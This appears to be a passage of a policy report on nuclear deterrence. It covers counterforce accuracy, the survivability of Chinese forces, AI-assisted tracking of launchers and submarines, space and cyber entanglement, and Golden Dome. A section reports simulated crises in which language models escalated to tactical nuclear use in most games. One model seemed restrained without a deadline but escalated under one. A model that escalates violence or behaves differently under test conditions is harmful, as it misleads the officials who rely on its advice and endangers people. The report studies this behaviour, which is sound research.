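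| Attack on each silo | Chance of destroying it, 1985 | Chance, recent estimate | Survivors out of 200 silos, 1985 | Survivors, recent estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two Minuteman III warheads | 79% | 96% | 42 | 8 |
| One submarine-launched warhead | 9% | 90% | 182 | 20 |

Accuracy has such a large effect because the destructive radius of a nuclear explosion grows only with the cube root of its yield. An attacker that halves the miss distance can destroy the same silo with an eighth of the yield. It can also aim three or more warheads at each silo. Planners used to stop at two because one explosion could destroy other warheads heading for the same target.

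The evidence on forces that hide is weaker. Lieber and Press studied how much of North Korea's road network modern sensors could watch. They assumed that satellites would pass over the roads every 24 minutes and that drones and other aircraft would add to the coverage (*A Stable Nuclear Future?*, 2019). They admitted in a footnote that the result could not be applied directly to countries as large as Russia and China (Ludvik, 2017, *Article Review 88*). Their data on submarines came from the Cold War. Snyder, Pelopidas and colleagues (2019), in *New Era or New Error?*, objected that Lieber and Press had given no technically valid basis for doubting the survival of American missile submarines.

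In *Living with Uncertainty* (2020), the Chinese scholar Wu Riqiang modelled attacks on China's forces by the Soviet Union in 1984 and by the United States in 2000 and 2010, and found that China's ability to retaliate was "far from assured" in all three cases. He inferred that Beijing needed very little to feel that it had a deterrent. That may be right, but a government can also accept a weak force because it cannot yet build a better one.

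CSIS applied Wu's model to China's forces in 2025 and to a projected force in 2035. In 2025 no missiles in silos survived an American first strike, and in 2035 at most two or three did. Mobile launchers did better if China had dispersed them to underground sites on high alert. Even so, at most 22 launchers survived in the 2030s, with fewer than 30 working warheads. This result assumes that American surveillance keeps improving. CSIS nevertheless warned Washington against trying to exploit the advantage. The United States would have to reserve perhaps half of its deployed warheads to deter Russia, and its conventional missiles might run short in a war or lack the range to reach China's inland silos.

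The silo result also depends on China leaving its missiles in place until the American warheads land. The Center for Global Security Research's *Continuity and Change in China's Nuclear Posture* (2026) judges that China is probably adopting an "early warning counterstrike" posture, firing after it detects an attack but before the warheads arrive. This posture could save many of the silo missiles, but Chinese leaders would have only minutes to decide whether the warning was real.

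### Time to decide

*Fractional Orbital Bombardment Systems* (Wright and Fetter, 2026) gives a timeline for an American president deciding how to respond to an enemy missile that takes half an hour to arrive. Satellites detect the launch within a minute. By minute 4, warning teams report how confident they are. If their confidence is medium or high, officials contact the president and the available advisers by minute 9, and a commander then gives a one-minute briefing. Radars confirm the attack at about minute 10, and the president has about seven minutes to discuss the options.

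Wright and Fetter compared this with a weapon that enters a low orbit and comes down before circling the Earth. It could arrive in about 20 minutes, and radars might not detect it until minute 15. The delay matters because American doctrine allows silo missiles to be launched on warning only after both satellites and radars have detected an attack. Leaders would have about 10 minutes to respond or get to safety, instead of about 20. An attacker still could not count on escaping retaliation, since the president might already have moved or planned a response during the crisis.

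If an attacker could disguise the weapon as a satellite, leaders might get only a few minutes' warning. As few as five warheads could then strike the White House, the Pentagon and three other command sites. Nearly all American nuclear weapons would survive, but their crews might never receive an order. Wright and Fetter thought the attack would be so risky that a state would consider it only if it already believed an American nuclear strike was likely.

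### How much retaliation is enough

In the early 1960s, McNamara defined "assured destruction" as the ability to kill 20 to 25 per cent of the Soviet population and destroy half of Soviet industry in retaliation. Analysts estimated that this would take 200 one-megaton warheads. Glaser and Fetter (2016) explain that the threshold mainly reflected diminishing returns, since further warheads would have added little damage. McNamara had not worked out what Soviet leaders were willing to lose. The estimates left out the effects of fire. Later studies that included them found that 70 one-megaton warheads could kill a fifth of the Soviet population, and 40 could kill a fifth of the American population.

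If the 65 warheads in the invented case each had a yield of 425 kilotons, like those on many Chinese missiles, each would devastate about 57 per cent of the area that a one-megaton warhead would, because the destructive radius grows with the cube root of the yield. Together they would equal about 37 one-megaton warheads, far below McNamara's 200 but close to the later figure of 40. The 30 Chinese warheads that might survive in the CSIS analysis would equal about 17.

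Whether 17 would be enough depends on how much retaliation it takes to deter a leader, which no calculation can settle. According to Press, optimists think even a small chance of losing a couple of cities would deter almost any leader. Pessimists reply that deterrence also has to work against leaders who are enraged or desperate, so retaliation must be certain and far more destructive. Nearly all nuclear-armed states have sided with the pessimists when designing their forces. China was the main exception for decades, but Press thinks it too now wants assured destruction.

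Wu (2013), in *Certainty of Uncertainty*, looked for a position between these two. China had long relied on "first-strike uncertainty", meaning an attacker's doubt that it could destroy every weapon. Wu thought that some doubt was not always enough, and asked how much was needed. He concluded from the history of China's forces that adversaries began to take its deterrent seriously once it had missiles that could reach them and that were mobile and concealed well enough to have some chance of surviving. He also quoted Denis Healey, a former British defence secretary, who said a 5 per cent chance of American retaliation would deter the Russians, but it took 95 per cent to reassure the Europeans.

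The average number of survivors can be misleading because a government may judge its own forces by a double standard similar to the one Healey described for allies. If each weapon in the invented case succeeds or fails independently, the number that arrive will almost always be between 50 and 80. But if the government suspects that its rival has secretly learned to track its launchers, it may see a nine in ten chance that 72 warheads would arrive and a one in ten chance that none would. The average is still about 65, but a leader who plans for the worst may put the force on alert.

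The attacker fears the opposite, that some warheads will get through. If an average of one warhead from a large force would get through after a first strike, and the weapons fail independently, the attacker still has a 63 per cent chance of suffering at least one nuclear explosion. With an average of three, the chance is 95 per cent. To reduce the average to one in the hypothetical case, the attacker would have to find and destroy almost 99 per cent of the launchers.

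Wu thought uncertainty helped stability because each side tends to overestimate the other's ability to retaliate while knowing its own more accurately. That makes an attacker cautious. But uncertainty may also lead a government to overestimate its rival's ability to find its weapons, which gives it a reason to fear attack. An assessor should therefore estimate the average number of warheads that would arrive, and also the chances of very few or very many arriving.

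### From better counterforce to instability

The argument that better counterforce makes nuclear war more likely has five premises:

1. A state becomes better at destroying its rival's nuclear forces.
2. The rival's countermeasures do not keep up.
3. Leaders notice the change.
4. They come to believe that a first strike would work, or that their rival is about to attempt one.
5. They act on that belief.

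Counterforce capability has clearly improved against silos, but the evidence is weaker for mobile launchers and submarines. Press objects that skeptics assess each new sensor separately, when a military searching for these forces would use many together. During the Cold War, the United States combined sensors with long observation of Soviet submarines' movements, and at times it trailed all of them. This is good evidence that a navy's submarines can become trackable, but it does not show how well today's submarines would avoid detection.

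Countermeasures can undo an improvement. Leitenberg (2026), in *US Counterforce Nuclear Weapon Capabilities*, notes that an attacker may be able to destroy an unprotected missile for years, then lose that ability when the missile is moved into a hardened silo. Fetter and Sankaran (2024), in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, describe a Soviet programme of the 1980s to build a mobile launcher that looked like an ordinary lorry, which satellites could not have picked out among the hundreds of thousands on Soviet roads. Countermeasures can also cost less than the improvements they defeat. A 1960s Pentagon study, described in Kent's *Thinking About America's Defense*, found that the Soviet Union could overwhelm any American system for limiting nuclear damage by enlarging its attack, and could do so for less money. But adaptation takes time. CSIS suggests that China may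 be using large numbers of missiles to compensate temporarily for weaknesses, such as noisy submarines, that will take longer to fix.

Leaders may not notice a change in the balance. According to Press, the Soviet Union often did not know how well its submarines were hidden, and a submarine force can go from a country's safest weapons to its most vulnerable without any sign. A rival that can track the submarines may then be tempted to strike while their owner still feels safe. Leaders can also fear a capability that does not exist. Their public statements are a poor guide to what they believe. Liu's *China now has the nuclear strength to hit back* reported a former Chinese colonel's claim that tunnels and other defences had given China a credible second strike. A Chinese officer would have reason to say this whether or not he believed it. Spending and alert levels are better evidence, because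 leaders can make reassuring statements without giving anything up.

Leaders who know they have an advantage may still doubt that a first strike would work. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* gives the optimists' argument that a small chance of one weapon surviving could be enough to deter the attempt. Fetter and Sankaran add that a rival may not use all its countermeasures in peacetime exercises, so an attacker cannot be sure that its tracking methods would work in a war. These are strong objections to the idea that a leader would attack out of confidence, but they are weaker if the leader thinks nuclear war is coming anyway. In the invented case, such a leader would be choosing between 65 explosions and 86, with no hope of escaping retaliation. Fetter and Sankaran warn that satellites could make this choice more urgent by showing that a rival was preparing to disperse its launchers, because the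 best time to attack would be before they left their bases.

History gives some reason to doubt that leaders would launch a disarming attack. Ludvik found that great powers had considered such attacks on small nuclear powers but had not carried one out in any of these crises. He credits mainly conventional deterrence, but also alliances, norms and geography. However, the cases are few, and none involved the sensors that Lieber and Press describe.

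Lieber and Press want the United States to improve its counterforce capability. They acknowledge the risk of arms races, but argue that the capability could deter rivals from starting a war and limit the damage if one began. Glaser and Fetter came to the opposite conclusion about China. They thought American and allied conventional forces could deter a Chinese attack without the ability to destroy China's nuclear weapons, so the small extra benefit would be outweighed by the danger that China, fearing a first strike, might use a few nuclear weapons early or lose control of some.

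Leaders can also respond without attacking, which makes the argument more plausible. In *Assuring Assured Retaliation*, Cunningham and Fravel (2015) warned that American capabilities might push China to expand its forces or adopt launch on warning. China has since expanded its forces and is probably moving towards launch on warning. In 2016 Glaser and Fetter cited a forecast that China would have slightly more than 100 intercontinental missiles by 2030, but the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists counts 475 launchers for them in 2026.

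China's arsenal may be growing for reasons other than fear of a first strike. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) questioned whether China still had the limited goal of nuclear stability with the United States. The Center for Global Security Research thinks China probably does not seek parity, but expects it to keep enlarging its arsenal as its leaders' view of their security changes. An assessor could look for clues to China's motives in what it builds. Mobile launchers and quieter submarines would fit a fear of losing the ability to retaliate. Silos fit that fear less well because satellites can easily find them, unless China plans to launch the missiles before incoming warheads hit them.

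## Artificial intelligence in finding nuclear forces and advising leaders

A state that keeps its missiles on lorries or in submarines depends on its enemies not finding them in time. AI could make them easier to find by searching data from satellites, drones and underwater microphones. Governments could also use AI to interpret warnings, draw up plans and brief leaders in a crisis, which might prevent a mistaken launch or help to cause one.

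### Searching for mobile missiles

Engineers train a machine-learning program to recognize missile launchers by showing it many example images, often with labels. The program adjusts its internal settings until it can tell launchers from other vehicles. It can then search new images and give each match a confidence score. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz (2026) describes how drones could watch roads continuously while algorithms combined their images with other intelligence fast enough to follow launchers almost in real time. He considers the evidence too limited to support even a weak claim about how AI will affect nuclear stability.

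In a doctoral thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Benjamin Chang (2021) simulated an American nuclear attack on China's mobile missiles and calculated the area that the United States would have to destroy to disarm China. In his simulation, AI reduced this area by a factor of 10 to 100. For example, if the launchers could be anywhere in 100,000 square kilometres and each warhead destroyed every launcher within 4 kilometres, covering the whole area would take about 2,000 warheads. A tenfold reduction in the area would lower this to 200, and a hundredfold reduction would lower it to 20.

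In Chang's simulation, the attack succeeded when Chinese forces were on low or medium alert. In CSIS's later modelling, China's launchers likewise did better once they had dispersed on high alert. Chinese leaders who believe such results have reason to disperse their launchers at the start of a crisis, which American officials might mistake for preparation to attack. Chang noted that China has countermeasures but still predicted greater nuclear tension. His results depend on how well the sensors and programs would work in a real search, which a simulation cannot establish.

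Even an accurate program produces many false alarms when it searches for something rare. Suppose a state hides 100 launchers among 200,000 vehicles of similar size. The enemy's program recognises 95 per cent of the launchers and wrongly flags only 1 per cent of the other vehicles. It flags 95 launchers and 1,999 other vehicles, so fewer than one alarm in twenty is real.

A second sensor, such as radar, helps a great deal if its errors differ from the first sensor's. In the table below, the second sensor has the same error rates as the first, and the attacker counts only vehicles that both sensors flag. The last row adds 500 decoys, each with an 80 per cent chance of fooling both sensors.

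| Search | Launchers flagged | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real | Launchers missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 95 | 1,999 | 5% | 5 |
| Two sensors | 90 | 20 | 82% | 10 |
| Two sensors against 500 decoys | 90 | 420 | 18% | 10 |

The second sensor removes most of the false alarms but doubles the number of launchers missed. If the attacker destroyed every launcher it flagged, ten would survive. If their chances of receiving orders and penetrating defences were the same as in the earlier example of a retaliation chain, about eight of their warheads would arrive. An air force hunting conventional missiles could accept this result, but a government hoping to escape nuclear retaliation could not. The attacker would do better if it could follow each launcher from the moment it left base, because it would not have to pick the launchers out from 200,000 vehicles, but it would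 have to avoid losing track of any.

Horowitz adds that the attacker's weapons have to arrive before the launcher moves. A launcher driving at 40 kilometres an hour covers 10 kilometres during a 15-minute missile flight, which would take it well outside the 4-kilometre radius in the example above. A missile that received updates in flight might still hit it, but the attacker would have to do this for all the launchers at nearly the same time.

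### Geist's case for the hider

In 1996 General Ronald Fogleman, the US Air Force's chief of staff, predicted that in the first quarter of the 21st century it would become possible to find, track and target anything moving on the Earth's surface. That period is over, and in 2025 Israel claimed to have destroyed only a third of Iran's launchers after years of preparation. Lin (2025) discusses Fogleman's prediction in *More Data Is Not the Answer*, a review of Edward Geist's book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023). Geist argues that such predictions keep failing for reasons that more sensors and faster computers cannot remove.

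The data may be wrong because sensors break and enemies plant false information. An analyst therefore needs a theory about which reports to ignore, and cannot get one by collecting more reports of uncertain quality.

The computation is also difficult, a problem that RAND's 2026 study of AI in warfare raised. If a satellite photographs ten identical lorries twice, an hour apart, there are about 3.6 million ways to match the lorries in the two pictures. With 20, there are about 2.4 quintillion. Computers can find the best match between two pictures without trying every possibility, but no known method is fast in every case when there are three or more pictures. Extra data can rule out some possibilities, but it also gives the computer more to reconcile.

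Lin points out that many real searches may be easier than these worst cases. But the argument is more relevant to a disarming nuclear strike than to an ordinary battle, because the attacker needs to know in advance that its search is not one of the hard cases.

Geist's strongest argument, about countermeasures, is that a state knows its own launchers better than its enemy does and can test decoys against its own simulated attacks. Geist thinks AI would be most useful to the state that is hiding its launchers, through the "fog-of-war machines" that RAND's study also described. *Deterrence under Uncertainty* (Karadeniz, 2025), another review of the book, lists deepfakes and radar deception among these machines' components.

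Lin quotes several experts who disagree. Rose Gottemoeller, for example, has warned that sensors everywhere, combined with the analysis of very large datasets, could let an enemy reliably detect mobile missiles and submarines. Lin finds it "absurd" to think that nuclear-armed states would let this happen without responding. They surely would respond, but they might do so too late, or build decoys that fool their own sensors but not a secret enemy sensor. Deception is also risky in a crisis, because a system that imitates the movement of launchers could convince the enemy that an attack is coming.

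### Submarines

Radio and light do not travel far through seawater, so navies search for submarines mainly by listening. Machine learning could help them recognise a submarine's sound and decide where to look. Navies could also place networks of sensors in chokepoints such as the waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. Task Force Ocean, a project of the US Office of Naval Research, set out to build datasets about the oceans and train programs to track better than people can, but Horowitz cites no results from it.

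Any delay makes the search much harder. An hour after a sensor last heard a submarine travelling at 10 kilometres an hour, it could be anywhere in a circle of about 310 square kilometres. After a day, the circle covers about 180,000 square kilometres. Underwater drones could follow a submarine more closely, but they are small, have little power and cannot easily send messages from below the surface. Horowitz writes that even a chokepoint would require so many sensors that a navy would first need better batteries and smaller electronics as well as better AI.

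AI could also speed up research on those parts. In *AI and International Security*, a paper from OpenAI, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) imagine that by 2030 AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times as fast. By 2040, the field would have made progress that would have taken a century at the old rate, and the last of the twelve planned American Columbia-class submarines would not yet have been deployed.

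This is a thought experiment, not a forecast. The same AI could also speed up research on quieter engines and better decoys, and it cannot change how seawater absorbs radio waves. But the side hiding submarines has a real problem, because a navy can replace sensors every few years but expects a submarine to serve for decades.

### Who is easier to find

The United States has no mobile nuclear missiles on land, so a better way of finding mobile launchers would not endanger its forces. Its silos are in known places, and it relies on submarines for the missiles that an enemy cannot locate. A breakthrough in tracking submarines could therefore hurt it badly. Britain would be even more exposed, because it keeps all its nuclear weapons at sea and its submarines must pass through known chokepoints.

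China's submarines also have to pass through chokepoints, and its mobile launchers are the target in Chang's simulation. Russia has mobile launchers too, but it can spread them over a larger country.

The United States has an advantage in computing. Pruet and colleagues estimate that it has more than five million specialised AI chips. Chang concluded in 2021 that American and allied control over the production of advanced chips would last at least another ten years. He thought this would almost certainly help the United States exploit autonomous weapons in a conventional war if they proved decisive. It is less clear how much the computing advantage would help in a search for nuclear forces, because China will always have better data than the United States about what Chinese launchers look like and where they go.

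### Warnings, plans and advice

Computers were part of nuclear warning long before machine learning. In 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported an American attack. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly decided that the system was wrong and reported a malfunction.

AI might give leaders more time by recognising a launch faster than existing software. In Wright and Fetter's timeline for a missile with a half-hour flight, American warning teams report about three minutes after satellites detect the launch, and the president has about seven minutes to discuss the options. If AI helped the teams report after one minute and nothing else changed, the president would have about nine minutes. But radars would still not confirm the attack until about minute 10, so the two extra minutes would come before confirmation. The president could use them to think, but might also be tempted to decide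 on weaker evidence.

A warning program would also have to learn from simulated attacks, because no real attack on the scale it must recognise has been recorded. It might fail in circumstances its designers did not imagine, or an enemy might hack it or feed it false signals. A future officer in Petrov's position might trust the machine over his own judgement, a tendency called automation bias. Horowitz thinks armed forces have good reasons to guard against this. They test their systems, they want full control over nuclear weapons, and they can train operators to notice errors. Tired or badly trained people also make mistakes, and a good program might catch some of those mistakes.

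Horowitz suggests that both the hopes and the fears may be correct at different times. People often trust a new technology more than it deserves, then may trust it too little as it improves, perhaps because they remember its early failures. The danger is therefore greatest if governments adopt AI while they trust it more than its performance justifies.

Shanahan argues in *Lt. Gen Jack Shanahan Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration* (2026) that the most serious risks may come from AI that shapes what commanders believe, including AI in the conventional intelligence and command systems that surround nuclear ones. Daryl Kimball makes a related point in the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026). A commander under pressure might never consider an option that an algorithm left off its list.

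*Averting AI Armageddon*, a 2025 study by the American think tank CNAS, names three factors that determine how dangerous a use of AI is: the role of humans, whether the AI becomes a single point of failure, and whether it favours attack or defence. The first two can interact. If five advisers all read the same faulty AI-generated summary, their agreement is only weak evidence that their advice to the president is right.

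Horowitz expects states that are confident in their ability to retaliate to take fewer risks with AI. The Soviet Union, which feared losing its leaders in a first strike, built the Perimeter system. Accounts differ on how it worked and whether it was ever fully deployed. Most say that if it detected a nuclear attack and the General Staff did not respond, it would pass launch authority to local commanders. By the same reasoning, China may be more tempted than the United States to automate its warning system, especially if it now plans to launch before enemy warheads land. A government might also adopt a riskier posture because it expected AI to make conventional war too fast for it to react.

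### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have begun to test how large language models, the technology behind chatbots, behave in simulated wars. In 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues found that several models tended to escalate in simple conflict scenarios. The same year, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) reports that the models in that study were more aggressive than the experts, and that the way the scenario was presented strongly affected the models' choices.

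Payne ran longer games with newer models. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two invented nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, each player assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both players moved at the same time, choosing from 30 actions that ranged from surrender to full nuclear war. A nuclear-level action had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of becoming more violent by accident, and only the player responsible was told that it was an accident.

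Nine games had no stated deadline and twelve did. The wins in the table leave out games between two copies of the same model.

| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Reached full nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 86% of games | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 64% of games | 14% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 79% of games | 7% |

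In 95 per cent of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield. After a nuclear threat or attack, the opponent backed down only 25 per cent of the time. No model chose any of the eight concessions on the list. Models reached full nuclear war three times. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice. In his main text, Payne attributes both of GPT-5.2's cases to accidents that followed an already extreme choice, but in some footnotes he writes that GPT-5.2 chose full nuclear war.

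The rules help to explain these results, since a model that escalated may simply have been playing the game well. On each turn, the side that escalated further gained territory, so a player that made a concession while its opponent stood firm would lose ground. A large enough lead won the game. The profile of one of the two leaders also described him as unpredictable and tolerant of risk, and some instructions included the warning that "this opportunity may not come again".

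But the rules did not force every player to escalate. When GPT-5.2 played a copy of itself, the game lasted 40 turns and neither side went beyond nuclear signalling, such as alerts and demonstrations. Each model played both leaders, and Payne found that its style stayed much the same in either role.

The most useful finding is that GPT-5.2 was restrained when it had no deadline but used tactical nuclear weapons in every game that had one. Someone who tested it only without a deadline would have thought it a cautious adviser. The finding comes from a few games, and Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of a deadline from the other details of each scenario. It is still a good reason to test any model under time pressure before officials use it in a crisis.

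The games are much weaker evidence about governments. Real leaders can fear for their lives, consult other people and refuse to choose from a list, and none has used a nuclear weapon since 1945. Payne suggests that models may lack the fear that restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962. He also notes that nobody is proposing to let language models make nuclear decisions. To study how a model's advice affects leaders, researchers would have to put groups of officials through the same simulated crisis with and without a model's help and compare their decisions. Even that would not show how officials would behave in a real nuclear crisis.

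### What governments say about human control

The United States has the most detailed policy on this subject. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Pentagon promised to keep a "human in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. Britain and France joined the United States in a similar statement that year.

In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Horowitz lists China, the United States, Britain and France, but not Russia, as the states that have said they will not integrate AI into key nuclear decisions. In 2018 President Vladimir Putin described Poseidon, an uncrewed underwater vehicle that would carry a nuclear weapon, though Horowitz notes doubts about how close it is to deployment. The US Air Force, by contrast,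 said in 2016 that it planned to have a crew aboard its new B-21 bomber, partly because the aircraft would carry nuclear weapons.

None of these statements is a treaty. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (November 2026) noted that governments had found it fairly easy to disavow AI launch decisions but had not formally committed to renouncing them. Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. According to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), they repeated that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", but their joint statement set out no steps for managing the risks. The article mentions no agreement on AI.

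Other countries want more. WGAU's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026) reports that in early December, 75 states committed to abolishing nuclear weapons called on all nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control. Kimball proposes a formal commitment by the nuclear powers and technical talks on automatic "firebreaks" that would block AI actions leading towards nuclear escalation.

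Governments would first have to agree on what human control means. The principle that Biden and Xi endorsed covers the decision to use nuclear weapons. The American policy also covers the information that leads to the decision, but an officer who approves a machine's summary without time to check it might still count as a human in the loop. Rivals would also find such a promise hard to verify, because satellites can photograph silos but not how an officer in a command centre uses software.

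## Attacks on satellites and computer networks that serve nuclear forces

Nuclear warnings and orders travel through satellites and computer networks, which an enemy could attack without striking any missiles. Armed forces also use many of these systems in conventional wars, so an enemy may have reasons to attack them that are unrelated to nuclear weapons.

### What satellites do for nuclear forces

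Early-warning satellites carry infrared sensors that detect the heat of a missile launch. Communication satellites relay orders to forces that cables and ground radio cannot reach. Navigation satellites, such as those of the American GPS, Russian GLONASS and Chinese BeiDou systems, help weapons find their targets. Surveillance satellites photograph an opponent's bases and intercept its radio signals.

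Losing GPS would not stop a missile that steers by its own instruments, though it might make the missile less accurate. Losing early warning would matter most to a government that plans to launch its missiles before enemy warheads land. American doctrine requires both satellites and radars to detect an attack before a launch on warning, so an enemy that blinded the satellites would remove that option unless leaders changed the rule during the crisis.

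The most important warning and communication satellites are generally in high orbits, many of them about 36,000 kilometres above the equator. Surveillance satellites usually fly a few hundred kilometres up, where they get better pictures but are easier to hit. China and Russia have both tested ground-launched missiles that destroy satellites by colliding with them. In *For Better or For Worse*, Acton (2019) wrote that both were also developing ways to strike satellites in high orbits.

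An attacker can make a satellite useless without destroying it. It can jam the radio link, in which case the satellite will work again when the jamming stops, or dazzle the satellite's camera with a laser. Russia's defence minister said in 2019 that the army had deployed a laser called Peresvet with at least five divisions of mobile nuclear missiles. In that role, an anti-satellite weapon protects second-strike capability by making the launchers harder to find.

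A large constellation of satellites is harder to disable than a small one. Suppose a country has four large warning satellites and needs three of them to watch every launch site. An enemy has to disable two. If the country replaces them with 150 small satellites and needs 100, the enemy has to disable 51. But if all 150 send their data to two ground stations, the enemy may do better to attack the stations.

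An enemy could also use a weapon that damages many satellites at once. American officials say that Russia has a programme to put a nuclear weapon in low orbit. Its explosion would damage every satellite in its line of sight, and the radiation it left around the Earth would damage others later. Russian and Chinese satellites would be among those damaged, so a state that relies on its own satellites in low orbit has good reason not to use such a weapon.

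### Surveillance and missile defence from space

Large satellite constellations also help a state look for its rival's mobile nuclear launchers, because they photograph the same roads more often and AI can search the images quickly. The rival could dazzle the satellites with lasers, but it would have to dazzle one after another, and using a laser whenever a launcher moved might reveal where to look.

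Missile defence could stop a retaliatory strike after the surviving missiles have launched. In January 2025 President Trump ordered a system, now called Golden Dome, to defend against all kinds of missile attack. The order included space-based interceptors, which are satellites designed to ram a missile while its engines are still burning.

The Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026) reports that the programme's director, General Michael Guetlein, described a narrower first stage in September 2026. By 2028 the Pentagon would connect existing systems to defend against small attacks by states such as North Korea and against "decapitation", a surprise attack on national leaders. A second stage, due by 2035, would use newer technology. Twelve companies had passed ground tests for the space-based interceptors by August, and flight tests are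 to begin in 2027. DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026) reported that the first large tests of Golden Dome as a whole focused on command software and the links between sensors and weapons.

Money is a further obstacle. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that a system able to carry out the whole order would cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years, while Guetlein put his programme at $185 billion over 10 years. *Appropriators slash Trump's $17B Golden Dome request in draft bill* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that a draft Senate bill in November 2026 sharply cut the administration's $17 billion request. The programme's deputy director said work was continuing with money already committed.

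Stein, Lewis and Lair (2026), in *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome*, estimated how many interceptors the United States would need in orbit. The number is large because the satellites circle the Earth, so most of them are in the wrong place when a missile takes off. An interceptor can reach the missile only if it is close enough to arrive before the engines burn out. In simplified form:

interceptors needed = missiles launched together × (area the satellites patrol ÷ area one interceptor can reach in time)

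Suppose North Korea launches four missiles from one base, and the defence takes 30 seconds to detect the launch and fire interceptors that travel at 4 kilometres a second. The result depends heavily on how long the missiles' engines burn.

| Engine burn time | Distance an interceptor can cover | Interceptors needed in orbit |
|---|---|---|
| 289 seconds | 1,036 km | about 410 |
| 190 seconds | 640 km | about 1,080 |
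| 100 seconds | 280 km | about 5,640 |

The first burn time is the one American officials gave for North Korea's Hwasong-15, the second is Stein and colleagues' estimate for the missiles in China's northern silos, and the third is for a hypothetical fast-burning missile. The physicist Richard Garwin argued in 1990 that engineers could build a missile that burned for 100 seconds and was only 5 per cent heavier than normal. If he was right, a small change to the missile would force the defender to buy about five times as many interceptors. The defender would also have to replace about a fifth of them every year, and would need twice as many to get two shots at each missile.

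Orbiting interceptors built to stop North Korean missiles would also pass over China. If 5,640 were in orbit and the missiles at China's Hami silo field burned for 190 seconds, more than 20 interceptors would be within reach of the field at any moment. That is far too few to stop a full attack from its 110 silos. But CSIS estimated that at most 22 Chinese launchers would survive an American first strike in the 2030s, so this many interceptors might threaten much of the remaining force. The calculation assumes that every interceptor works and that China does nothing in response. Chinese planners could shorten the burn time, build more missiles or attack the interceptors, and they have a reason to start before the system exists.

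Stein and colleagues think that, of these countermeasures, faster missiles and extra warheads would do little harm to stability, but regular dazzling, attacks on satellites and nuclear weapons in orbit would weaken it. Attacking the interceptors may also be cheap. A 1990 study at Lawrence Livermore estimated that small ground-launched weapons had a cost advantage of about 40 to 1 over undefended interceptors, although the anti-satellite missiles that China and Russia have tested probably cost much more than the study assumed.

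Supporters of Golden Dome reply that the United States has to protect its own ability to retaliate. In April 2026 a Pentagon official told senators that rivals' missiles were a grave threat to the American second-strike capability (The Washington Times, 2026). This argument is strongest for a defence against decapitation, an attack on American command sites. Wright and Fetter's scenario for such an attack involves as few as five warheads, so even a small defence would make the attempt less attractive. Defences around the command sites could do this without weakening China's or Russia's ability to retaliate against the rest of the country, but interceptors in orbit could not be limited to protecting those sites.

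### How a conventional attack could turn nuclear

Acton (2018), in *Escalation Through Entanglement*, explained how a country could start a nuclear war without meaning to. His argument can be set out in four steps:

1. Two nuclear powers are fighting a conventional war, and both use satellites, radars or communication networks that also serve their nuclear forces.
2. One side attacks such a system to gain an advantage in the conventional fighting.
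3. The other side finds that its nuclear warning or communications are failing and has to guess why.
4. It guesses wrong, or fears what may happen next, and moves towards using nuclear weapons.

The first two steps are plausible because armed forces have practical reasons to use the same equipment for nuclear and conventional operations, and to attack an enemy's shared equipment. One set of satellites is cheaper than two. Acton found that China, Russia and the United States were all planning to attack the command systems that support an enemy's conventional forces. American early-warning satellites can detect conventional missiles as well as nuclear ones, so a state firing conventional missiles at American bases would gain by blinding the satellites.

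The United States could be similarly tempted to attack Russian or Chinese early-warning satellites. Boost-glide weapons ride a rocket to high speed and then glide through the atmosphere, where ground-based radars can hardly detect them. If the United States used non-nuclear versions against Russia or China, that country's early-warning satellites would probably be its best means of detecting the launch. American commanders would then have a reason to destroy those satellites to help a non-nuclear strike succeed, even though the satellites also warn of nuclear attack.

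Acton identified three reasons the victim might escalate. It might act while it still could because it feared losing the ability to retaliate, which is the familiar problem of crisis stability. It might also misread the attack as preparation for a nuclear strike. The third reason, which he called the "damage-limitation window", applies mainly to the United States. American forces plan to destroy some of an enemy's nuclear weapons if a nuclear war begins, and leaders who saw their command system failing might think they were about to lose the chance to do so.

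In a later preface, Acton stressed that he did not think such an attack would work. He believed China and Russia would keep their second-strike capability, but that American leaders might not understand how little an attack could achieve. Entanglement can therefore be dangerous even when both sides could retaliate, because a frightened government may act on a mistaken view of its options.

China is probably moving towards launch on warning. Acton warned in 2019 that this change would make strikes on China's warning system more dangerous.

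### Objections to the entanglement argument

The Atlantic Council's *Are dual-capable weapon systems destabilizing?* argues that the United States and other countries have struck systems capable of both nuclear and conventional missions without causing a nuclear war. It adds that such systems can strengthen deterrence, which it calls "deterrence through entanglement", because an attacker planning a first strike cannot be sure how many nuclear targets there are, and leaders might decide that attacking any of them is too risky.

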